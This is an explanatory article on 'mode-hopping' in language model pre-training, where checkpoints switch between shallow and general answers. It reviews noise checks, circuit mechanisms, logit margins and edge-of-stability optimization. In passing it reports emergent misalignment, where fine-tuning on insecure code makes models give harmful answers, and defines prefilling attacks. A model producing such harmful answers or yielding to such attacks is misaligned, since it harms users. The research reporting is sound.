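# Mode-hopping in language model pre-training: local stability, checkpoint averaging and the loss landscape

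## What mode-hopping is and how it was observed

During mode-hopping, a language model switches suddenly and repeatedly between two ways of answering. Researchers observe it by putting the same questions to successive saved copies of a model from a single training run. One copy gives answers that follow a surface pattern, the next gives the answers that doing the task would produce, and a little later the surface pattern returns. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) coined the term in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They found the behaviour in four openly published models, at a stage of training when the usual measures of progress show nothing odd. They argue, based on what happens to a model from one training step to the next, that the ordinary mechanics of optimization do not explain it.

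### Pre-training in brief

A language model is a large function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building one. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the true next token gets more probability. The loss measures how far the model still is from doing this well. For a text of N tokens it is

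L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average of minus the log-probability that the model gave to each true token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At a loss of 2 nats, the true token gets a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average.

At each training step, the program draws a batch of text and computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. The optimizer then moves the weights roughly the opposite way, and the learning rate, η, sets how far. Because a batch is only a sample of the data, every gradient has a random part, called gradient noise.

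Most language model developers use the optimizer Adam or a close relative. For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and makes the update

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, the overall size of the gradient largely cancels, and a weight seldom moves much further than η in one step. The averages m and v make up the optimizer's state. Anyone who wants to resume a run where it left off needs them as well as the weights.

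During pre-training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which is a complete model that can answer questions like any other. The text that the model processes between two successive checkpoints is called a training window. Across checkpoints, the loss falls smoothly and scores on standard tests rise fairly smoothly, so people often think of pre-training as a steady process in which general skills gradually replace shallow patterns.

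### The models and the tests

Checking that picture requires a long series of checkpoints, which few developers publish. Wen and colleagues used two model families whose developers release both data and checkpoints. OLMo3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B), and Apertus, from Switzerland, has 8B and 70B models. In an earlier version, a May 2026 blog post with the same title, Wen, Wu and colleagues reported a little over 40 intermediate checkpoints for Apertus and hundreds for OLMo3, so the finer-grained evidence is about OLMo3.

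The study covered only general pre-training, not the later stages in which developers change the mixture of data. In general pre-training the text arrives in random order, so no window differs systematically from its neighbours. The models were not short of training either, since they received between 9 and 90 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. That rule is a standard estimate of how much text makes the best use of a computing budget, and comes to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

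The main suite has six tests. Each contrasts a shallow answer, which the model can reach by copying or recalling a pattern, with a general answer, which it can reach only by doing the task. Wen and colleagues call the two "parrot" and "intelligence". In five of the tests, the prompt gives solved examples, or demonstrations, followed by an unsolved item.

| Test | What the prompt shows first | Test item | Shallow answer | General answer |
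|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Reviews with swapped labels, so that praise counts as negative | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive answer | Equations that all have the solution 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | Correct sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthy answer | Claims that are plainly true or plainly false | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there | False | True |
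| Intuitive answer | Nothing | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball; price of the ball? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop persona | About 90 to 100 innocuous facts about an unnamed person, here Adolf Hitler | The name of the person's doctor | None fixed in advance | Theo Morell |

The study's central example is a version of the successive-answer test that Wen and colleagues call "answer+1". A shortened prompt runs 8 − 7 = 1, then 1 + 1 = 2, then 192 − 189 = 3, and ends with 68 − 60. The first three sums are correct, and their answers count upwards. A model that continues the count will answer 4, while one that subtracts will answer 8. Both rules fit the demonstrations, so only the last item can distinguish them. The real prompts have 32 demonstrations, so the shallow answer, which continues the count, is 33. There are 494 test sums.

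Wen and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two candidate answers, rather than having it write out an answer freely, and mark the item correct if the general answer gets the higher probability. Blind guessing would score about 50%, while a score near 0% means that on practically every sum, the model gives a higher probability to the next number in the count than to the right result.

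OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion (T) tokens of training. At 2.19T it scored 0%. At 2.21T it scored 81.7%.

A mode here is a checkpoint's tendency to give shallow or general answers on a particular test. A score is not enough to determine whether a distinct mechanism inside the network produces each tendency.

### Results on the other tests, and the effect of size

For the flipped-answer test, Wen and colleagues used eight standard datasets for classifying text by sentiment or topic. With the true labels, the models score between 80% and 100% throughout training. With swapped labels on IMDB, a set of film reviews, the small models never score above 50%, according to the blog version. The small models keep labelling praise as positive despite 24 demonstrations that label it negative. The large models often follow the demonstrations, but not at every checkpoint.

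The 7B model is even more likely to follow the pattern in the demonstrations when they all repeat the same answer. One of these tests asks how many times a letter occurs in a word, after four demonstrations with the same count, and OLMo3-7B stays near 0% accuracy on it throughout pre-training. OLMo3-32B gives the general answer more often on the repeated-answer tests, though it can suddenly stop doing so. Accuracy on surprising truths and common misconceptions rises and falls over training instead of improving steadily.

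The intuitive-answer test uses puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set that psychologists use because a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. Wen and colleagues made 200 variants of each of three puzzles by changing the objects and numbers. On the bat-and-ball puzzle and a puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day, OLMo3-7B mostly keeps giving the intuitive answer. The hopping appears mainly in OLMo3-32B, and only after substantial training.

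In the persona test, OLMo3-32B identifies Hitler from the innocuous facts about 90% of the time from 2T tokens onward, but its accuracy on questions that need a second step, such as the name of his doctor, swings between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. This is the least certain of the numerical results because the test has only five questions per person, so changing one answer can move the score by 20 points or more.

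In two further experiments, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint rather than only prompting it. They trained it further on a small, narrow dataset and looked at what it had learned beyond that dataset. One experiment used code with security holes. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on such code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the new experiment, after the same fine-tuning, some checkpoints along the run gave more probability to harmful answers than before, and others gave slightly less.

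Size, then, does not remove the hopping so much as shift it. A small model often gives the shallow answer throughout, which makes for a flat line. A larger one reaches the general answer on the same test and sometimes loses it again, and on easier tests it may hold on to it. The largest models hop on harder tasks. The advantage of size also depends on what one holds fixed. At an equal number of training tokens the large models give general answers more often, but when Wen and colleagues plot the same scores against the total computation spent, the advantage disappears. (A 32B model needs more than four times the computation of a 7B model for every token, so at equal computation it has processed far less text.)

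These results don't measure how often models hop in ordinary use. Wen and colleagues built the tests around tempting wrong answers, and a test shows hopping only if the model can give both the right answer and the wrong one.

### Is it only noise?

The obvious suspicion about a jagged curve is that the measurement is noisy. Chance in the choice of test sums is easy to dismiss. With 494 independent items and a true accuracy of 81%, the standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 494), or about 1.8 percentage points, against a drop of 81. (The items share a format and a pattern, so they are not really independent. But the test draws on the same pool at every checkpoint, and the pool cannot account for a difference between checkpoints.)

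The scoring leaves little room for chance either. Comparing two probabilities involves no random draw, so the same checkpoint and prompt always get the same mark. It also avoids marking a correct answer wrong because the grading program doesn't recognize its phrasing. The persona test has no fixed wrong answer, so Wen and colleagues instead sampled 200 replies to each question. The choice of demonstrations is random, so they averaged the results over four random seeds. A score of 0% therefore requires all four draws to fail on essentially every sum. The hopping also appears when they plot the difference between the two probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks.

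The paper's main check against noise is a comparison with ten ordinary datasets, which cover sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge. Scores on these datasets, measured in the same way at checkpoints from the same runs, form smooth curves for both OLMo3 and Apertus. The smooth curves are good evidence against any fault that would disturb all measurements alike. They are weaker evidence that nothing else in the model changes, because the shallow route and the general route usually lead to the same answer on an ordinary dataset. For example, a model that labels "a great movie" as positive from habit gets the same score as one that works out the rule from the demonstrations, so switching from one to the other would not change the score.

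The differences between checkpoints also persist after pre-training. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5T tokens that did well across the suite and one at 4.9T that did badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training with some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on robustness to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to continue. The 4.5T checkpoint beat even the final pre-training checkpoint on both measures. Two hand-picked checkpoints are a small sample, but an error confined to the toy prompts probably would not carry over to such different tests.

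### Could the checkpoint files be faulty?

Another possibility is that the run went smoothly but an error in saving, converting or uploading the checkpoint from 2.19T tokens left it defective. Its score would then collapse and the next checkpoint's score would recover, as in the central example. Averaging over seeds does not rule this out.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) describes an oddity of this sort in the published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. The paper studies the readout, the last matrix in the network, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. He, Shen and colleagues took internal states from one checkpoint and decoded them with the readout from another. For states from step 47,000 of Pythia-1B, the loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55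 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. States from the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, gave the same spike with the same three readouts: 1.93, 4.06 and 1.78 nats. The smaller Pythia-160M showed no spike at step 116,000. He, Shen and colleagues take this as consistent with an anomaly specific to the released Pythia-1B checkpoint.

The parallel is imperfect because the loss figures come from a readout combined with another checkpoint's internal states. They do not establish that the step-116,000 model predicts badly when all its own parts are used together. Still, the episode is a reason to ask whether a defective file could produce Wen and colleagues' results.

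Several features of the hopping make that unlikely. It recurs many times in a run and occurs in four models from two independent developers, so many files would have to be bad. Scores on ordinary datasets also stay smooth, although damage large enough to ruin two-digit subtraction should affect word problems too. And a model with scrambled weights should drift towards guessing, at around 50%, rather than continue a count correctly on all 494 prompts.

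The pattern across datasets is the strongest evidence against defective checkpoint files as the cause, because a defective checkpoint should do badly on everything. Wen and colleagues measured how scores on different datasets correlate across checkpoints. On the flipped-answer test, the correlation between sentiment datasets and topic datasets is close to zero, and even SST-2 and IMDB, both collections of film reviews, correlate at only 0.43. Yet when the team had a language model paraphrase the reviews in each of these two sets, scores on the original and paraphrased versions correlated closely. The hops are therefore reproducible and specific to a kind of material, and a random defect would produce neither result. Larger models do show higher correlations between datasets, and the checkpoint at 4.5T, which is good on nearly everything, suggests that some of the variation belongs to the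 checkpoint as a whole, but that part is too small to explain the hops.

In an experiment on the choice of training data, Wen and colleagues continued pre-training one intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint themselves on randomly sampled text. The "answer+1" score hopped in that run as well, and only the starting checkpoint came from the public release.

Computing the loss of the single checkpoint at 2.19T on fresh text and comparing it with the losses of its two neighbours would directly test whether the file is defective, and would take little compute. A defect would rule out the most vivid example of mode-hopping but would not affect the rest of the evidence.

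### The distance between two checkpoints

The three scores in the central example are 20 billion (B) tokens apart, and explaining them in terms of optimization requires converting that distance to training steps. *Olmo 3*, the developers' own report (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), says that each step of the 32B model's pre-training used 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 8,388,608 tokens. Twenty billion tokens therefore took about 2,384 steps, and the first of the three checkpoints comes after roughly 259,000 steps. The 7B model used batches half as large, so it took about 4,800 steps to train on the same amount of text.

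The learning rate at that point follows from the schedule. It rose from zero over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell along a cosine curve towards 6 × 10⁻⁵, which it was due to reach after T = 5.93T tokens. After t tokens it is

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)).

For t = 2.17T the cosine is 0.409, so η is 6 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.704 × 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The formula only approximates the real run. Ettinger and colleagues stopped the run early, at 5.5T tokens, and report a final rate of 6.21 × 10⁻⁵, while the formula gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adjusting the curve to match their figure would bring the rate at 2.17T closer to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, a difference too small to matter here.

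In the central example, the learning rate fell by only about 1% between 2.17T and 2.21T tokens and was still above 70% of its peak, so the collapse and recovery happened under nearly constant conditions. "Sudden" here means within a few thousand steps. The three scores show that the model's answers changed within one stretch of about 2,400 updates and changed back within the next, but not whether either change took a single update or most of the stretch.

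## What counts as a mode: a behaviour, a mechanism or a region of weight space

The word "mode" has three meanings in the research relevant to mode-hopping. So far it has meant a behaviour, the way a checkpoint tends to answer a particular test. It can also mean a mechanism, an algorithm that a circuit (a particular set of parts inside the network) carries out. In work on the geometry of training, a mode is a region of weight space where the loss is low.

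A model's behaviour, mechanism and region of weight space do not always change together. Reordering the neurons in one layer of a network, and the connecting weights to match, gives a different point in weight space that computes the same function. A slight change in the weights can also switch the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied, even though the model stays in the same low-loss region and keeps all its circuits. Test scores alone cannot show that the weights have jumped from one low-loss region to another, which is what the word "hopping" suggests.

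### What Wen and colleagues measured

The main suite measures only behaviour, but in the May version Wen and colleagues defined modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". In September they dropped that definition and wrote of "parrot- and intelligence-like computations", though they still explained the hopping in terms of competing circuits.

Both versions rest on the argument that the two ways of answering differ in their computation and that behaviour can reveal the difference. A checkpoint that prefers 33 on practically every sum must be continuing the count in some way, so its answers identify the rule that the output follows. But they don't show which parts of the network apply that rule, or whether the parts that subtract have stopped working or still work but are outweighed.

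Wen and colleagues did take some measurements inside the network, but to test whether the complexity of a model's internal states predicts how well it generalizes. One measure was effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions over which the internal states spread. For each measure they picked the layer that correlated best with the probability of correct answers, and the average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. Picking the best of many layers inflates the correlation for any measure, and random numbers treated the same way reach 0.4. Even within one layer, checkpoints that generalized well could have a high or a low effective rank. These summary measures give no internal signature of the general mode, though they are too coarse to rule out distinct circuits.

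### What it would take to identify a mechanism

To show that two behaviours come from two mechanisms, a researcher has to find the parts responsible and change the behaviour by altering them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did much of this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* for a two-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks used in language models. They trained it to predict sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The network can identify which process produced a sequence and recall its statistics, or it can estimate the statistics from the sequence itself, which also works for processes it wasn't trained on.

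Gibson and colleagues first compared the network's predictions with those of ideal versions of these strategies, a behavioural test like those in Wen and colleagues' suite. Then they measured which earlier positions each layer drew information from and found that these attention patterns changed along with the predictions. Finally, they traced a circuit for each strategy by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and recording how much the prediction changed.

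Different behaviours can share some circuitry, however. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained another two-layer network to label a handwritten character after two labelled examples. Early on, the network took the label from the examples. Later it used the label it had memorized in training, provided that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. They tracked the change by swapping the labels in the examples, much as in the flipped-answer test.

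They then built hybrids from the first layer of one checkpoint and the second layer of another. Hybrids with the second layer from the end of training behaved much like the original checkpoints at every stage after an initial period. When they held the first layer fixed instead, the behaviour largely stopped changing. The switch therefore happened in the first layer, and both strategies used the same second layer.

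A similar transplant could test the central example of mode-hopping. The test would copy a block of layers from the OLMo3-32B checkpoint at 2.17T tokens into the one at 2.19T and check whether the subtraction comes back. Only about 2,400 steps separate the two checkpoints, so their layers should be reasonably compatible.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran an experiment of this type on real language models in *Copying Before Suppression*. They gave Pythia models sentences that break off just before a recipient's name. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. The right continuation is Mary, which occurs once, but early in training the models tend to choose John, which occurs twice. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name on 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its loss on a fixed sample of text nevertheless kept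 falling, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin intervened on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Using separate prompts, they selected a set of heads that seemed to favour the wrong name. When they replaced the output of these heads with its average over prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference moved towards the right answer. This showed that the heads contribute to the error, but not what they compute. They therefore also changed the name that the heads received from its first mention, leaving the second mention alone. The heads' contribution shifted to the substituted name, which shows that they copy the name.

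In the fully trained model, a different head lowers the score of the repeated name. That head directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final parameters into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The model then chose the right name on 68.7% of prompts, and its average preference moved 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same change moved the average preference 68% and 41% of the way, respectively.

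Evidence like this would justify calling the two modes distinct mechanisms. But the Pythia episode is only a partial model of mode-hopping, because the dip happens once, within the first 3,000 steps, while one computation is still undeveloped. OLMo3-32B, by contrast, loses the ability to subtract on the "answer+1" test after about 260,000 steps, even though it could do so earlier.

### How a switch can happen with both circuits present

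A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Inside a transformer, each part adds its output to a running sum, and the last layer reads the logits off that sum. Contributions to a logit therefore roughly add up. The quantity that decides between two answers is the margin, the log-odds of the general answer over the shallow one:

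m = log [ p(general) / p(shallow) ].

When each answer is a single token, the margin m between the general and shallow answers is the difference between their logits. If the general circuit adds G to the margin and the shallow circuit subtracts S, then m = G − S. The model gives the general answer a higher probability whenever G exceeds S, even slightly, so the more probable answer can change without either circuit appearing or vanishing.

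Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, showed that a small change to this balance can change a model's answer. They gave GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple", and it copied in 96% of cases, although both answers had logits of around 15 by the final layer. Two attention heads reduced copying, mainly by lowering the score of the copied word. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to that word by five, changing two of the model's 33,264 attention values, the model gave the true fact in 50% of cases instead of 4%.

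Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of OLMo3-7B, they found that the heads were much less specialized. In GPT-2 small, the intervention did not work for subjects that were rare in the original prompts. So it would be surprising if two or three heads controlled the balance in a 32B model, but adding contributions together is a more general feature of transformers.

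If the margins on the 494 sums follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, we can estimate how far the mean must move to produce a hop. Accuracy is the share of sums with a positive margin, Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 81% corresponds to a mean of +0.88s, and fewer than one correct answer in 494 corresponds to a mean of about −2.9s or lower. The mean margin therefore fell by about 3.8s between the two checkpoints and rose by about the same amount by the third.

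Wen and colleagues do not give a value for s, but we can make a rough guess from the accuracies and mean margins that Dahiya and Blondin report. When Pythia-160M chose the right name on 31.7% of prompts, its mean margin was −0.753 nats, which under the same assumption implies an s of about 1.6. Their three models with a transplanted head give values between 1.1 and 1.7. If s were similar on the subtraction test, the hop would have moved the mean margin by roughly 4 to 6.5 nats. For comparison, Pythia-160M's margin rose by 4.5 nats between step 2,000 and the end of training. The guess uses numbers from another task and much smaller models, so it could be off by a large factor.

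A shift of this size still does not require a circuit to disappear. With the made-up values s = 1 nat, G = 12 and S = 11.1, the mean margin is +0.9. If G falls to 10.1 and S rises to 13.0, the mean margin becomes −2.9 and almost every answer is wrong, although the general circuit keeps 84% of its strength. The arithmetic does not explain why the strengths should change that much within 2,400 steps and then change back.

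### Could the choice of metric create the jump?

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, and scores of this kind can make gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued this about skills that larger models seem to acquire all at once. Suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 60% to 90% as models grow. The chance of getting all five right then rises from 8% to 59%. Multiple-choice scoring also hides gradual improvement, because the score doesn't change until the right answer becomes more probable than every other option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed sudden gains on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of these two kinds of scoring. When they rescored some cases with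 continuous measures, the jumps disappeared.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain after such rescoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of exam questions improves sharply once the pre-training loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous measures. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that continuous measures smooth some jumps but not others.

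However that debate is resolved, the objection has less force against mode-hopping. Scoring each item by the sign of its margin can make a change look more abrupt, but it cannot reverse the change's direction. If the margin on every item rose steadily during training, no item could go from right to wrong, and accuracy could never fall. So when accuracy falls and recovers, margins must also have fallen and risen, though the scoring may exaggerate how far.

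As a check on this, Wen and colleagues also plotted P(correct) − P(incorrect), and the hopping remained. That measure is continuous, but it saturates as well. If the two answers together have probability q, the difference equals

q · tanh(m/2),

an S-shaped curve that is steep around m = 0 and flat at both ends. When the margin falls from +2 to −2 nats, the difference goes from 0.76q to −0.76q. When the margin falls by the same 4 nats from −4 to −8, the difference changes by less than 0.04q. It also shrinks if the model moves probability to some third answer, even if the margin stays the same.

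The check does exclude a tiny wobble around zero, because a swing from +0.5 to −0.5 on a single item requires the margin to move by at least 2.2 nats. But this is only a lower limit, and the log-odds themselves would be a stricter measure. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments on the inside of networks, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) say they trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. One reason is that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In a more extreme example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising a probability by less than 1 percentage point, from 99% to 99.9999%, takes an increase of 9.22 in the logit.

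Plotting the margin could change how we understand mode-hopping, because it might reveal movement where accuracy is flat. OLMo3-7B stays near 0% on the letter-counting test, but its margin could be swinging by several nats while staying below zero, which would not visibly change accuracy.

The two modes might also be ends of a continuum. Suppose the mean margin varied across checkpoints along a single bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2s. About 26% of checkpoints would then score above 90% and 26% below 10%, while only 10% would score between 40% and 60%. Accuracy would appear to switch rapidly between two states, even though the mean margins clustered around zero. A histogram of the mean margins at OLMo3's hundreds of checkpoints would help to distinguish a continuum from two distinct modes.

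Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a logit difference can change because one answer's logit rises or because the other's falls. Reporting each answer's log-probability separately would help here too, by showing whether a collapse begins with a stronger shallow answer, a weaker general one, or both.

### One mode per checkpoint or one per dataset

If a whole model changed its way of answering, its scores on different datasets should rise and fall together, but on the flipped-answer test they do so only partly. Wen and colleagues report correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between sentiment datasets across checkpoints. The correlation between SST-2 and IMDB is 0.43, so one score accounts for about 18% of the variance in the other. Between sentiment and topic datasets, the correlation is below 0.1, or less than 1% of the variance. Noise would lower all these correlations, but scores on paraphrased versions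 of the same reviews correlate strongly, which suggests that noise is not the main reason the others are low.

Wen and colleagues think that SST-2 and IMDB require the same general concept, sentiment, but differ in their shallow patterns. IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more words like "happy" or "sad", which make the habitual label more likely. The models give the shallow answer more often on IMDB. In the margin, S is larger on IMDB, so G has to be larger to change the answer.

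A constant difference in S is not enough to explain the low correlation, because the margins on the two datasets would still rise and fall together as G varied. The correlation between scores could be low because the score on one dataset stays near its floor while the other changes, or because S varies separately for each dataset. Correlating the margins instead of the scores would help to distinguish these explanations.

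Average correlations are higher in the larger models, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that generalization becomes more universal with size. But part of the rise may occur because small models score near the floor on several datasets, and scores that vary only through noise will not correlate strongly with other scores.

All these correlations compare datasets within the same test, so they do not show whether a checkpoint that follows flipped labels also tends to solve the bat-and-ball puzzle. On the present evidence, a mode describes how a checkpoint behaves on one kind of material. Any explanation based on training mechanics therefore has to allow for changes that flip the answers on one dataset but not another.

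## What standard optimization dynamics predict

Wen and colleagues' "standard optimization dynamics" include training at the edge of stability, jumps along river valleys and the oscillating loss that comes with them. These dynamics occur in many training runs. If they were enough to produce mode-hopping, we would not need to suppose that circuits compete. Whether they are enough depends on how far and how fast they move the weights, much of which we can work out using a model with a single weight.

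### Gradient descent on a quadratic

Suppose the loss depends on one weight x as L(x) = ½cx², with its minimum at zero. The constant c is the curvature, which determines how steeply the loss rises on either side. The gradient is cx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x ← x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x.

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. If ηc is less than 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If ηc is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative, so the weight crosses the minimum at every step but lands closer each time. If ηc is above 2, the weight lands farther away each time and diverges. For a given learning rate η, the weight therefore converges only if the curvature c is below 2/η.

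A real model has billions of weights, and the curvature depends on the direction in weight space. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures. As long as the loss is roughly quadratic nearby, the distance from the minimum along each eigenvector of the Hessian follows the one-weight formula independently, with the eigenvalue as c. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and both distances shrink. At 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the weights diverge in the steep direction and converge in the gentle one.

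### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that training tends to reach the stability limit even when the learning rate is initially well below it. They trained image classifiers on the full dataset at every step, which removes gradient noise. The largest curvature, known as the sharpness, rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there.

In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the stability limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. A quadratic loss would have diverged, but the real loss kept falling, unevenly from step to step but consistently over longer stretches. This regime is called the edge of stability. The usual explanation for the recovery is that large oscillations push the weights towards regions of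 lower curvature. Cutting the learning rate by a third made the sharpness rise again until it reached the new, higher limit.

Adam changes the limit in two ways. It divides each weight's update by √v, so the curvature that matters is the preconditioned curvature, which takes this rescaling into account. It also averages recent gradients, and in an oscillating direction successive gradients partly cancel. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the largest preconditioned curvature settles near

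(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is the fraction of the old average m that Adam keeps at each step. At the common setting of 0.9 this is 38/η, or 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that the higher limit is one reason why Adam is so forgiving. The unscaled curvature can keep rising, because v adapts to it.

In the central example of mode-hopping, the learning rate was nearly constant, so the limit on the curvature barely changed. The learning rate schedule therefore cannot have caused the model to cross that limit and return.

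### Do language models train at the edge?

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct study so far. It covers more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. From each checkpoint, the researchers simulated further training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, at learning rates above and below the actual one. They counted a checkpoint as at the edge of stability if the simulation began to diverge close to the actual learning rate. In one example, the simulation stayed bounded at the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate.

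The simulations first needed a correction for directions of negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards. In these directions the factor 1 − ηc exceeds 1, so a quadratic model diverges at any learning rate, although real training does not. After warm-up, the strongest negative curvature was less than a tenth of the strongest positive curvature.

Many but not all checkpoints were at the edge of stability. Training left the edge once the learning rate had fallen far enough, and sometimes did not return. With one small model, training spent more of the run at the edge with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences than with batches of 256.

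The evidence on the OLMo family is less direct. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measured how far the weights of OLMo-2 7B, from the generation before OLMo3, could move along the update direction before the loss rose. They used this distance to calculate a proxy for sharpness, which fell early on and then grew for the rest of pre-training. The limit also grows as the learning rate decays, so this pattern is consistent with OLMo-2 being near the edge but does not establish it. In smaller runs, where they could compare the preconditioned curvature with the limit, the two matched while the learning rate was constant.

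OLMo3-32B was plausibly training at the edge at around 2.2T tokens, because its learning rate was still high and its batches held eight times as many tokens as the largest of the three just mentioned. However, Cai and colleagues found that the batch size needed to reach the edge varies between datasets, and their largest model had about a fortieth as many parameters as OLMo3-32B.

Being at the edge also does not mean that the whole model jumps back and forth between two points. Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied Muon, a newer optimizer, without its usual momentum in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026). In language models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, the expected change in loss per step was close to zero. In the one-weight model, this happens only at ηc = 2, where every step exactly reverses the one before. But successive updates in the language models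 were far from exact reversals.

### Adding gradient noise

Gradient noise keeps the weight from settling even when ηc is well below 2. Let ξ be this noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn afresh at every step:

x ← (1 − ηc)x − ηξ.

The old displacement and the new noise are independent, so their variances add. Once the variance V of the weight has stopped changing, it must satisfy V = (1 − ηc)²V + η²σ², which gives

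V = ησ² / [c(2 − ηc)].

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* to explain why training at a constant learning rate never settles. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) had already solved the problem with and without momentum in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

Under the same equation, a fraction (1 − ηc)ᵏ of a displacement remains after k steps, and this fraction is close to e^(−ηck) when ηc is small. The displacement therefore falls to about 37% of its original size after roughly 1/(ηc) steps, the relaxation time. The noise adds ½cV to the loss on average, which equals ησ²/[2(2 − ηc)]. When ηc is small, this is about ησ²/4, whatever the curvature.

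| ηc | Factor per step | Relaxation time (steps) | Typical displacement (in units of ησ) | Added loss (in units of ησ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 22 | 0.25 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 100,000 | 224 | 0.25 |

In the last three rows, the weight wanders about a hundred times as far in the flattest direction as it does at ηc = 0.1, with almost no increase in loss. A smooth loss curve therefore does not show that the weights are staying in place.

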